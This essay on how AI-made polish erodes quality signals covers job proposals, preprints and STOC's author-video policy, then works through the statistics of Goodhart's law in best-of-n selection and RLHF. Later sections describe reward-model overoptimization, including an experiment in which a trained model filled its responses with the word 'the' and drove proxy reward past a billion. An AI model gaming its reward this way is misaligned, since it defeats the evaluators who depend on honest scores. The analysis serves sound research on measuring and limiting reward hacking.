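In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes a proposal from the job post and the worker's profile. Proposals written with it averaged 11.9 points, against 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. The relationship between effort and score reversed among these proposals, with workers who spent twice as long scoring about 0.2 points lower. They may have edited the draft and removed some of what raised the score. By the spring of 2024, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher was worth only as much as a $15 price cut across all applications that employers appeared to have considered, and the score no longer predicted a five-star result. Effort still predicted that result almost as well as before, but employers could no longer tell from the proposals which applicants were hard-working.

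Unlike in the two-type example, the proposals did not all become alike. Their scores varied more than before, so an evaluator who checked only whether a feature still varied would have missed the change.

Other things changed over the same period. The average job drew 63 applications instead of 29, more applicants were new to the site, and AI may have altered which jobs people outsourced or how well workers did them. Results are known only for hired workers, and the later sample has just 1,659 of them, so a small link between score and result may remain. The language model that rated the proposals might also rate machine-written text too highly, although on a small sample it agreed with human readers about as well as two readers agreed with each other. The timing supports the explanation that good proposals lost value because they became easier to write, since their value began to fall after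 ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and fell further after the site introduced its own tool.

Galdin and Silbert estimated the damage by fitting a model of the market to data from before ChatGPT and simulating the same market without written signals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures assume the signal is lost completely, but employers' behavior in 2024 suggests a smaller loss. The results also depend on the estimate that jobs are somewhat more costly for able workers to take on, which makes it hard for those workers to compete on price alone.

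### Complex prose in scientific manuscripts

Once polished writing is easy to produce, it could become uninformative about quality, or even a bad sign. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found the latter among some scientific papers. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from three archives covering most academic fields. To find papers written with a language model, they compared the words in each abstract with those typical of human abstracts and of abstracts that GPT-3.5 had rewritten. They measured writing complexity by sentence length and syllables per word. As a stand-in for quality, they recorded whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

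Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if their authors showed no sign of using a language model, but less likely if there were signs of one. The pattern held in all three archives and after controlling for field and month of posting. It also appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference.

In the two-type example, the correlation should fall to zero, so a negative correlation needs a further explanation. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex machine-written language often disguises weak research. That would follow if authors with less to report let the model write more of the paper. But they identify language model use from the words of the abstract, so among the flagged papers, complexity may partly measure how heavily the authors relied on the model. Reviewers may also mark down sound research because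 the prose seems machine-written. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have identified a cause, and they note that their detector probably misses authors who heavily edit the model's text.

In the same data, authors who started using language models went on to post between 36% and 60% more papers, depending on the archive, than similar authors who did not. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions showed some of the largest increases, up to 89%. Writing in English had probably been hard for many of them for reasons unrelated to their science. Polished prose has always partly reflected fluency in English, so evaluators who stop relying on it may treat these authors more fairly.

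A single index of complexity can also hide opposite changes in its components. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined 21.36 million scientific abstracts from 2020 to 2024 and found that vocabulary became sharply more complex in 2024 while sentence structure became simpler. An evaluator who uses polish as a proxy should therefore test its components separately. Kusumegi and colleagues tested syllables per word separately and found the same reversal.

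### Conference papers that authors may not understand

At the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, the feature is a paper with an important new result. Writing one used to require understanding the problem, but according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without that understanding. The organizers worry about too many submissions, more mediocre papers, and speakers who cannot answer basic questions about their own work.

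For the 2027 conference, STOC's organizers limited each author to five submissions, made all submissions public under the authors' names, and allowed everyone to use language models. They also required a video of an author explaining the paper. According to the *Author Video Instructions*, the video should run 20 to 30 minutes and cover the results, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. AI may help with the slides, but an author must give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, though production quality does not count.

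In Spence's terms, the organizers are replacing a signal that became easy to produce with one that they believe still takes more effort without understanding. Someone who knows a proof can talk about it for half an hour with little preparation, while someone who doesn't has to learn it first. The difference may be smaller than the organizers hope, since an author could read out an explanation written by a language model. Live questions would be harder to prepare for.

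The explanation gives the organizers' reasoning but little data on quality. Submissions rose from about 800 in each of the two previous years to the 1,665 on STOC's public list, despite the new limit. This is consistent with papers becoming easier to write, but it can't show whether the additional papers are worse, because AI also helps experts prove more theorems. The case also shows why an evaluator has to say which quality the feature is supposed to indicate. A proof can be correct even if its author can't explain it, so the author's understanding hardly matters for judging the theorem, but it matters a great deal for choosing a speaker or hiring a researcher.

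### Questions to ask of any feature

An evaluator can ask who is now able to produce a feature, how much time and money it takes them, and whether that amount still depends on the quality of the response. If the tools have changed since the existing data were collected, the evaluator needs a small experiment to answer these questions. The evaluator takes some responses that experts rated good and some that they rated poor, has someone bring both groups up to the same level of the feature as quickly and cheaply as possible, and records the time and money spent. If bringing an answer to 600 words costs a cent in both groups, length will stop separating good answers from poor ones as soon as it is rewarded. If the feature is passing tests that a program's author has not seen, poor programs need real repairs while good ones need little work, so the feature should remain informative for longer.

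The result can go out of date, because a new tool can change how much effort it takes to produce the feature with or without the content. Whether the feature is safe to rely on also depends on the reward. A feature that takes an hour to fake may be safe when the reward is a $100 job and useless when it is a university place.

When the responses come from a language model in training, padding takes no human effort, but we can still estimate the difficulty of producing it. In best-of-n, the measure is the number of responses one has to draw. If one response in 20 is padded, a batch of 20 contains at least one padded response 64% of the time. In RLHF, the measure is the penalty on KL divergence. If the starting model produces a certain kind of response one time in a hundred, producing only that kind incurs a penalty of β × ln 100, or about 4.6β, where β here is the strength of the penalty. At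 β = 0.1, this is less than half a point of reward, so producing only such responses improves the training objective whenever the reward model scores them more than half a point above average.

How easily training can produce the feature without the content depends on how often the starting model already writes such responses, not on their quality. When the feature is length, an evaluator can estimate this by sampling long responses from the starting model and asking experts which are informative and which are padded. If informative and padded responses are equally common and earn the same reward, the optimal solution to the RLHF objective makes both more frequent by the same factor.

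## Calculating what selection alone does to the correlation

Selecting responses for a feature can yield less quality than an evaluator expects, even when the feature tracks quality for good reasons and is hard to fake. The evaluator can calculate this shortfall from the correlation measured on natural responses. The calculation applies to choosing among existing responses, as best-of-n does, but not to asking a writer or a model for more of the feature.

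### Expected quality of the longest answer

Let F and Q be the length and quality of an answer, each measured in standard deviations from the average over many answers to the same prompt, and let r be their correlation. Assume that F and Q are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and a plot of one against the other forms an elliptical cloud.

The part of quality that length does not predict is U = Q − rF. Its covariance with F is r − r = 0, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. Knowing an answer's length therefore reveals nothing about U, which averages zero, so

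average quality at length F = rF.

With r = 0.5, answers that are two standard deviations longer than average are one standard deviation better on average. For any selection based on length alone, the average quality of the selected answers is r times their average length, with both measured in standard deviations from the overall mean.

If an evaluator draws n answers and keeps the longest, and length follows a bell curve, the expected length of that answer in standard deviations above the mean depends only on n. At r = 0.5, its expected quality is half as many standard deviations above the mean. The last column shows how many answers an expert would have to compare to get about the same quality by picking the best one.

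| Answers drawn | Length of the longest | Its expected quality | Answers an expert would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +1.77 | +0.88 | 3 |
| 100 | +2.51 | +1.25 | 6 |
| 1,000 | +3.24 | +1.62 | 12 |

Suppose the average answer has 200 words and earns 6 points, with standard deviations of 100 words and 1 point. The longest of a hundred answers then has about 450 words and earns 7.25 points on average. If its quality were as exceptional as its length, it would earn 8.5. The longest answer also earns less than the average 6 points about 8% of the time.

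*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) describes the mistake geometrically. The naive forecast follows the long axis of the elliptical cloud, while the average quality at each proxy value lies on a flatter line. Because this line is straight, average quality rises by the same amount with each equal increase in the proxy. In the normal model, selection on an imperfect proxy is inefficient but never counterproductive.

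Random errors in the experts' marks lower r and raise the standard deviation of the marks by the same factor. The product of the two stays the same, so the forecast in points does not change.

### Correlation within a selected group

Suppose the evaluator keeps only the longest tenth of the answers and measures the correlation again. All of these answers are long, so the standard deviation of their length falls from 1 to s = 0.41. The unpredicted part U is independent of length, so it varies as much as before, with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²) = 0.87. Within the group, quality is still rF + U, which gives

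correlation in the group = rs / √(r²s² + 1 − r²).

| Answers kept | Standard deviation of length | Average quality | Correlation of length and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Longest tenth | 0.41 | +0.88 | 0.23 |
| Longest hundredth | 0.31 | +1.33 | 0.18 |
| Longest millionth | 0.19 | +2.47 | 0.11 |

In every row, an extra standard deviation of length is still associated with half a standard deviation of quality. An evaluator should therefore expect a low correlation among optimized responses even if the feature relates to quality exactly as it did on natural responses, so a low correlation doesn't prove that the feature has become useless.

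Statisticians call this range restriction. An evaluator who selected on length alone can recover the correlation among all answers. Let r′ be the correlation in the selected group, and let k be the standard deviation of length among all answers divided by the standard deviation in that group. The correlation among all answers is then r′k / √(1 − r′² + r′²k²). For the longest tenth, r′ = 0.23 and k = 2.43, so the formula gives the original 0.5.

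However, the estimate needs a lot of data. With 50 answers from the longest 1%, the margin of error on a correlation of 0.18 is about ±0.27, so the evaluator could not distinguish it from zero. The evaluator could clearly see from the same 50 answers that average quality had risen by more than a standard deviation. Comparing the average quality of optimized and natural responses is therefore usually the better use of expert labels.

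When the proxy rewards things besides length, the correlation can change sign. Suppose C stands for everything other than length that makes an answer good, and is independent of length, F. Quality is 0.5F + 0.87C, and a reward model scores each answer F + C. Among answers with the same score, one that is a standard deviation longer must have a standard deviation less of C, so it is 0.37 standard deviations worse. Longer answers are still better at the same C, and answers with a score of 3 are on average about two standard deviations better than the starting average, but an evaluator who examined only answers with that score would conclude that length harms quality.

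### How selection divides between quality and noise

For a reward model, it is often more natural to write the proxy score as M = Q + Z, where Q is quality in points and Z is the error. Gao and colleagues give the expected quality of a response with score m when Q and Z are independent and normal:

average Q + (m − average Q − average Z) × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(Z)).

Here Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The bracket is the amount by which the score exceeds the average score, and the fraction is the share of that excess that comes from quality. Noise accounts for the rest. Selecting for a high score therefore raises quality and noise in proportion to their variances.

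Suppose a proxy score is the sum of quality, with a variance of 1, and independent noise, with a variance of 3. The scores then have a standard deviation of 2 points and a correlation of 0.5 with quality. The best-scoring of 100 responses is about 5 points above average, of which about 1.25 points are quality and 3.75 are noise. Quality's share of the gain is r², or 0.25. Quality rises by r = 0.5 standard deviations for each standard deviation of the proxy, which is 0.5 points of quality for every 2 points of proxy score.

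An evaluator can also use the formula to decide what to spend money on. Halving the noise variance from 3 to 1.5 raises the share of the proxy's variance that comes from quality to 40%, and raises the expected quality of the best-of-100 winner from 1.25 to 1.59 points. Drawing 1,000 responses with the old proxy would raise it to 1.62. In this example, halving the noise variance improves the winner nearly as much as drawing ten times as many responses.

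Gao and colleagues show that the formula also holds approximately if the noise is non-normal but confined to a narrow range. In both cases, expected quality always rises with the proxy score. In their experiments, measured quality eventually fell, so they inferred that the noise broke these assumptions or that another Goodhart mechanism was involved.

### A guarantee when error is independent of quality

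Real errors need not follow a bell curve. A weaker guarantee holds whatever the shape of their distribution, as long as they are independent of quality, so that good and poor responses have the same chance of any given error. Under that condition, favoring higher scores does not lower average quality. Kwa and Thomas (2023) prove this in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* for a rule that keeps every response above a threshold, and a similar argument covers any rule that favors higher scores.

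The rule multiplies the probability of a response with score M by a weight w(M). If the rule favors higher scores, w never falls as M rises. A threshold rule has weight zero below the threshold and a constant weight above it. The ideal solution of RLHF has a weight proportional to exp(M/β). For best-of-n, the weight is n × uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the share of responses with a lower score. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that at n = 64, about half of the selected responses come from the top 1% by score.

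Let h(q) be the expected weight of a response of quality q, averaged over its possible errors. With the same error, a response worth 7 points would score two points higher than one worth 5, so its weight would be at least as large. Errors have the same distribution for both, so the better response also has at least as large an expected weight. The same argument applies to any two qualities, so h(q) never falls as q rises.

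Now draw two responses independently, with qualities Q₁ and Q₂. The product

(Q₁ − Q₂) × (h(Q₁) − h(Q₂))

is never negative, because the better response never has the smaller expected weight. Multiplying out and averaging gives twice the difference between the average of Q × h(Q) and the average of Q times the average of h(Q). This difference is therefore at least zero. Average quality after selection is the average of Q × h(Q) divided by the average of h(Q), so it is at least the average of Q, which completes the proof. The only other requirement is that these averages are finite.

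The guarantee is only that selection does not lower average quality compared with no selection. Stricter selection can still give a lower average than milder selection. Suppose half the answers are worth 4 points and half 8, and a coin toss decides whether an answer's score gets 10 extra points. The average quality without selection is 6, and no cutoff brings it below that. Keeping scores of at least 7 raises the average to 6.67, because this removes only poor answers. Keeping scores of at least 10 brings it back to 6, because only the coin toss then decides which answers are kept. Keeping scores of at least 15 raises it to 8, because only good answers with the extra points score that high.

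Independence is a strong assumption, and Thomas and Kwa doubt that it holds for ambitious plans, which can have larger effects and also be harder to evaluate. A commenter on their post objected that proxies typically fail because they behave differently in unfamiliar situations, which has little in common with random noise. Without independence, selection can favor wrong answers even when scores are bell-shaped. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) show in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* that this happens at large n if the scores of wrong answers vary more than those of correct answers.

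### Heavy-tailed error

How much quality ends up improving depends on how common very large errors are. In a bell curve, fewer than 1% of values more than 4 standard deviations above average are also more than 5 above. If the chance of exceeding z instead falls as 1/z³, about half of the values above 4 are also above 5. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, as z grows, the chance of exceeding z shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−cz) with c > 0.

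Suppose half the answers to a prompt have a quality of 5 points and half have 7, for an average of 6. Each of three proxies equals this quality plus an independent error. The table shows the average quality of the answers each proxy scores highest. In the first column of results, the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In the second, the error exceeds z with probability e^(−z), which also gives a standard deviation of 1. In the third, it exceeds z with probability 1/(1 + z)³, which gives a heavy tail but a standard deviation of only 0.87.

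| Answers kept | Bell-curve error | Exponential error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Top half | 6.68 | 6.76 | 6.93 |
| Top tenth | 6.98 | 6.76 | 6.81 |
| Top hundredth | 7.00 | 6.76 | 6.54 |
| Top thousandth | 7.00 | 6.76 | 6.29 |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 7.00 | 6.76 | 6.06 |

On natural answers, the heavy-tailed proxy looks like the best of the three. Its correlation with quality is 0.76, against 0.71 for the others, and it does best when the evaluator keeps the top half. Under strict selection, it loses nearly all of its advantage over random choice. The evaluator would not have foreseen this from the correlation or from a test with mild selection.

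To reach a score of 10, a good answer needs an error of 3 and a poor one needs an error of 5. With bell-curve errors, good answers reach this score about 4,700 times as often as poor ones, but with the heavy-tailed errors only 3.4 times as often. To reach a score of 107, a good answer needs an error of 100 and a poor one needs an error of 102. Under the heavy-tailed distribution, these errors are almost equally likely, so a score that high barely helps distinguish good answers from poor ones.

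*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both outcomes. In both, quality Q and error Z are independent, and the evaluator keeps responses whose score exceeds t.

Their Theorem 5 gives conditions under which strict selection is useless:

- Quality has a finite average.
- The error is *subexponential*, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. If Z₁ and Z₂ are two independent errors, the chance that Z₁ + Z₂ exceeds x, divided by the chance that Z₁ alone does, approaches 2 as x grows. A very large sum then almost always comes from one very large error.
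- Quality has a sufficiently lighter tail than the error. For some p > 1, tᵖ times the chance that Q exceeds t, divided by the chance that Z exceeds t, approaches zero.

Under these conditions, the average quality of the kept responses returns to the average of all responses as t grows. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The heavy-tailed column meets the conditions because quality there never exceeds 7.

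Under Theorem 6, the average quality of the kept responses grows without limit as selection becomes stricter, provided two conditions hold. Quality must have a finite average and no upper limit, and the chance that the error exceeds t + 1, divided by the chance that it exceeds t, must approach zero as t grows, as it does for a bell curve. If quality has an upper limit, as in the table, the average approaches that limit instead, according to a theorem by Gui and colleagues. Neither theorem covers exponential errors, because the ratio stays at 0.37 however large t becomes.

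These results describe extreme selection, but the effects can appear at practical values of n. In a simulation by Kwa and colleagues, quality had twice the standard deviation of the error, so the correlation between proxy and quality was about 0.89. With normally distributed errors, quality kept rising as n grew to 65,536. They also tested six combinations of a moderately heavy-tailed error with one of two distributions of quality. In five, quality peaked at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000 and then declined.

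Quality that rises with n is weak evidence that the error has a light tail. Gui and colleagues simulated errors from Student's t-distribution, a bell-shaped distribution whose tails can be made heavier or lighter. With the heavier tails, quality peaked and fell before n reached 512 at all six correlations they tried, though the fall was later and smaller when the correlation was higher. With the mildest tail, quality was still rising at 512, although by their theorem it must eventually return to its starting level. An evaluator who has tested n = 512 therefore cannot assume that n = 5,000 is safe.

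### Strong, weak and benign forms

When quality and error are both normal, Goodhart's law takes the benign form that Majka and El-Mhamdi describe. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that in this case the correlation between proxy and quality among the top-scoring responses falls toward zero extremely slowly.

Exponential errors produce the weak form, the plateau in the middle column above. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so however large an error a response needed to pass the threshold, its score exceeds the threshold by the same amount on average. Once the threshold is above 7, good and poor answers that pass therefore have the same average score, and the correlation is exactly zero.

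If the error follows a power law and quality has an upper limit, the correlation becomes negative, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the strong form. Among answers that score at least 10 in the heavy-tailed example, the good ones average 12 and the poor ones average 13. The poor answers needed a larger error to reach 10, and the larger the minimum a power-law error must reach, the more it tends to exceed that minimum. Ranking these answers by score would therefore put too many poor ones first. The average quality of all the answers that score at least 10 is still 6.54, above the starting level of 6, so the strong form in this sense means that the evaluator has selected too hard, not that random choice would have been better.

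When quality also follows a power law, the correlation among the top responses depends on which tail is heavier. It approaches 1 if quality has the heavier tail. An evaluator who marks answers out of ten cannot rely on this, because marks with an upper limit have no heavy tail.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a cautious rule of keeping at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the answers when the correlation is ρ. The minimum is the top 48% for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. The rule is too strict for the heavy-tailed example, where it would require keeping 87% of the answers although the top half is much better. For bell-curve errors, no limit is needed. The correlation alone cannot determine how much selection is safe, because it gives too little information about the tail.

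Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption that error and quality are independent. In their normal case, quality has variance a, error has variance b, and their covariance is c. Above a high threshold m, average quality is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

while the correlation among the selected responses shrinks in proportion to 1/m. They assume that a is larger than b, which guarantees that a + c is positive. The correlation on natural responses has the same sign as a + c. In the normal model, then, a positive natural correlation is enough for quality to keep rising under selection, even if the error depends on quality. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, each extra point of threshold brings 0.67 points of quality if c is zero and 0.78 if c is −0.3. Quality gains more in the second case because good responses tend to have negative errors, which they must overcome to score high.

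Their other case combines heavy-tailed errors with dependence, so that worse responses tend to have larger errors. As the threshold m rises, average quality falls to its minimum, which Majka and El-Mhamdi call the strong form. The proof for independent errors rules this out. With this dependence, a lighter tail makes average quality fall faster. If the density of an error of size z falls as 1/zᵏ, average quality falls as 1/mᵏ⁻¹, so doubling the threshold cuts it to a quarter for k = 3 and to an eighth for k = 4. An evaluator who has established that errors are light-tailed still has to check whether they depend on quality.

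### Testing the tails of reward models

Observing a reward model's errors requires knowing the true quality of the responses, so Kwa and colleagues examined the scores instead. They reasoned that light-tailed scores usually mean light-tailed errors. They tested two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 short texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat were approximately normal, as were the Pythia-based model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret, with an outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

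Random sampling rarely produces extreme scores, so they also searched for token sequences with unusually high Starling scores. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above Llama's average and was extremely unlikely under Llama. A model that produced it one time in a hundred would gain less than 0.03 in average reward at a KL divergence of about 13, whereas best-of-1,000 has a KL divergence of about 5.9. The search found no way to get an enormous reward at a low KL divergence.

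With 16,000 samples, the tests reveal little about responses rarer than one in 16,000, which training can make common. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and both reward models are small by current standards. Even if the scores are light-tailed, the errors may depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that they do, because Gao and colleagues saw quality fall under optimization, which independent light-tailed errors would not cause. They also mention that a better search might find heavy tails, or that the reward models in Gao's experiments might have had them.

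A heavy tail would be especially dangerous in RLHF. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some other model earns an arbitrarily high average reward at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero from the starting model. It behaves like the starting model almost all the time but very occasionally produces a response with a very large reward. If these rewards come from error, quality need not improve at all. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n avoids the severe version of this problem for a class of rewards with tails lighter than a power law, because the expected reward can grow only as a power of log n. This limits the proxy score but does not ensure that quality rises.

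To test whether training finds such solutions, Kwa and colleagues built a heavy-tailed error into the reward for a Pythia 1B model. They treated an ordinary reward model's score as true quality and added a term that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. Halfway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" somewhat more than usual. By the end, its responses consisted largely of "the" and the proxy reward had passed a billion, even though the training procedure adjusted the KL penalty to keep the divergence near a target. Kwa and colleagues note that capping the reward would have prevented this, so the experiment shows that a heavy tail can cause this failure but doesn't measure how often real reward models have one.

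An evaluator with correctness labels can test the errors more directly. Gui and colleagues suggest taking the incorrect responses and plotting the logarithm of the share that scores above each level. As the score rises, the curve gets steeper if the errors are light-tailed, approaches a straight line if they are exponential, and flattens if they are heavy-tailed. Reading the plot this way assumes that errors are independent of quality, so the evaluator should also check whether the top-scoring responses are better than average.

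Gui and colleagues ran this second check on public data, with 32 responses per prompt, for 65 combinations of a task and a reward model. In 59 of them, the top eighth of responses by score was correct at least as often as the average response. The six exceptions all came from one programming task. In three of them, the highest-scoring of 32 programs was correct less often than a randomly chosen one, by 17 percentage points with InternLM2-7B, 16 with a Starling 7B model and 8 with Nemotron-340B. Independent errors cannot produce a real drop like this, however heavy their tail, so in these cases the errors must have depended on whether the program was correct.

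## Checking whether optimized responses leave the measured range

An evaluator who forecasts quality from the natural correlation assumes that quality keeps rising with length at the measured rate. If they measured that rate on answers of 100 to 300 words, they have little evidence about answers of 800 words. The extremal effect occurs when the relation fails outside the measured range. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal error to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that extremal error is harder to anticipate.

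Manheim and Garrabrant call the problem model insufficiency when the relation between length and quality is curved, and a change in regime when the longest answers come from a different process. Their example of a change in regime is wind speed, which relates to height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer.

### When more length stops helping

Suppose natural answers average 200 words, with a standard deviation of 50, and that the average quality of an answer of w words is

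6 + 0.01 × (w − 200) − 0.000025 × (w − 200)².

Other differences between answers add variation with a standard deviation of one point. A straight line fitted to the natural answers predicts about 8 points at 400 words and about 10 at 600. The true average peaks at 7 points at 400 words and falls to 6 at 600.

This is hard to detect from the natural answers. Only 2% of them exceed 300 words, and at that length the line is wrong by about 0.2 points. If experts mark 100 natural answers, the estimated slope will typically be about five standard errors from zero, but the estimated bend will be less than one. They would need to mark about 500 for the bend to typically reach two standard errors. They would find the problem much sooner by marking ten answers of 600 words, because the forecast is wrong by four points at that length.

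A reward model can fail in the same way. Gao and colleagues describe one whose training data contain only cases where longer answers are better. It learns that longer is always better and keeps rewarding length after length stops helping. They expect failures outside the training range to be the main reason measured quality eventually fell in their experiments.

The relation between proxy and quality can also stop holding at a limit on what is possible, as in Garrabrant's example of points inside a circle. Suppose proxy and quality are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6, both measured in standard deviations from the average, and we discard every point more than 4 units from the center. This removes only about 0.2% of the points, so the measured correlation hardly changes. At a proxy value of 3.8, the correlation predicts a quality of about 2.3, but no remaining point with that proxy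 value has a quality above 1.25. Only about one point in 500,000 lies beyond 3.8, so best-of-1,000 would rarely reach that region, but training with a weak KL penalty could. In writing, the limit might be a reader's time, since reading headings and summaries leaves less time for the content.

### When the longest answers are of a different kind

Suppose that 99% of the natural answers to a prompt are ordinary and 1% are padded. Lengths are normally distributed within each group, with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 50 for ordinary answers, and a mean of 400 tokens and a standard deviation of 100 for padded ones. Length and quality have a correlation of 0.6 among ordinary answers, but quality does not depend on length among padded ones. The quality of padded answers is on average one standard deviation lower than that of ordinary answers and varies by the same amount.

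The padded answers lower the overall correlation only slightly. The ordinary ones contribute 0.99 × 0.6 × 50 = 29.7 to the covariance of length and quality, and the difference between the groups subtracts about 2. Dividing the remaining 27.7 by the product of the overall standard deviations, 54.5 tokens for length and about 1 for quality, gives a correlation of 0.51. An evaluator who marks 100 random answers has a 37% chance of seeing no padded ones.

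Among very long answers, the proportions reverse. Only about one ordinary answer in 32,000 exceeds 400 tokens, which is four standard deviations above the ordinary average, but half of the padded answers do. A million natural answers include about 31 ordinary ones and 5,000 padded ones longer than 400 tokens, so more than 99% of the answers above that length are padded.

If an evaluator draws n answers and keeps the longest, quality rises and then falls as n grows. The table gives quality in standard deviations from the ordinary average. The forecast multiplies the correlation of 0.51 by the expected length of the longest answer, assuming lengths follow a single bell curve.

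| Answers drawn | Forecast quality | Chance that the longest is padded | Actual average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.8 | 9% | +0.8 |
| 20 | +0.9 | 16% | +0.8 |
| 100 | +1.3 | 54% | +0.2 |
| 300 | +1.5 | 88% | −0.7 |
| 1,000 | +1.6 | over 99% | −1.0 |

A test with ten draws would confirm the forecast almost exactly. But average quality peaks at just under 20 draws and drops below its starting level at about 125. The guarantee that selection cannot lower average quality requires errors that are independent of quality. It does not apply here because the answers most overrated by length are bad.

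Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, show a similar split. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined a model with 4 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. The model's responses had either fewer than 2,000 tokens or between 10,000 and 25,000. Of the short responses, 88% were correct, compared with 0.6% of the long ones. Some of the long ones probably ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. The model had already been trained extensively, so its responses are not natural in the sense used here, but they show that very long responses can form a separate group.

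Repetition explains part of this pattern. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as looping if it contains the same sequence of 30 tokens at least 20 times. When models always chose the most probable next token, 30% of responses from OpenThinker3-1.5B looped, compared with 4% from QwQ-32B, the larger model that had generated its training examples. In one case, the smaller model counted some word pairings correctly, then restated the same fact about them until it reached its length limit. Pipis and colleagues found that the longer a model has repeated itself, the higher the probability it assigns to continuing the repetition. A response that starts to loop is therefore likely to become extremely long, which would produce a cluster of extremely long responses instead of a gradual decline in frequency as length increases.

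### How training makes a rare response common

Training against a reward can have the same effect as drawing many answers. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal RLHF model multiplies each starting probability by exp(reward/β) and divides by the number Z that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call this distribution p\* and let p be any other. Writing out the definitions shows that the training objective for p, its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the starting model, equals

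β ln Z − β × (KL divergence of p from p\*).

Only the second term depends on p. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so p\* is the best choice.

The mixture of ordinary and padded answers shows how this reweighting can make a rare kind of response common. Let the reward be one point per 100 tokens. Ordinary answers then earn 2 points on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, and padded answers earn 4 with a standard deviation of 1. The average of exp(reward/β) over a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ is exp(μ/β + σ²/2β²). Dividing this average for the padded answers by the one for the ordinary answers shows that training multiplies the odds of a padded answer by

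exp(2/β + 0.375/β²).

At β = 1 this factor is about 11, which raises the share of padded answers from 1% to 10%. Average quality is still 0.17 standard deviations above the ordinary average, because the ordinary answers have also become longer and better. At β = 0.5 the factor is about 245, 71% of the answers are padded, and average quality is 0.54 standard deviations below the ordinary average. At β = 1/3 more than 99% are padded. An evaluator who sampled enough from the starting model could have found every type of answer the optimized model produces.

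Actual training only approximates this solution and can also favor responses that appear nowhere in the data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) shows this for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Suppose the starting model gives two responses equal probability, and one rater prefers the first while another prefers the second. The DPO loss is then smallest whenever the trained model also gives them equal probability, whether that is 50% each or 5% each with the remaining 90% on a third response that nobody rated. In a small simulation, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO and two related methods did put substantial probability on unseen responses.

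### The shape of the relation between length and reward

Whether a reward model pushes responses out of the measured range depends partly on how its scores change with length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* measured this relationship instead of assuming it was linear. The paper trained reward models based on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on human preferences between an assistant's replies. It then fitted a small network to map a response's length alone to values that correlated as closely as possible with the reward. The network could learn a curve of almost any shape.

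For responses shorter than 100 tokens, reward rose almost linearly with length. Beyond 100 tokens the curve was much flatter and in some cases fell slightly. An evaluator who had fitted a line to the short responses would have overestimated how much the reward model favors long ones.

The curve describes reward, not quality, so the bend does not show where extra length stops being useful to readers. The curve also pools responses to different prompts, whose reward scores are not strictly comparable. The preference data come from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless collection, and *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median response there is short, at 57 tokens for preferred responses and 51 for rejected ones. Most of the data therefore lie in the straight part of the curve. When the experimenters used the uncorrected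 reward model to label pairs and trained Qwen2.5-7B on them with DPO, the model's answers on AlpacaEval averaged 254 tokens. AlpacaEval's prompts are different and may call for longer answers, but the measured curve is based on few examples at that length.

Other reward models have different curves. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems, measuring how often each model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one. The correct answers averaged about 171 words at ordinary length, and the test was repeated with the same answers stretched to about 477. An older model based on DeBERTa scored the correct answer higher more often when it was stretched. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, scored it higher less often. Fein and colleagues consider this an overcorrection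 because it led the models to score short wrong answers above long correct ones.

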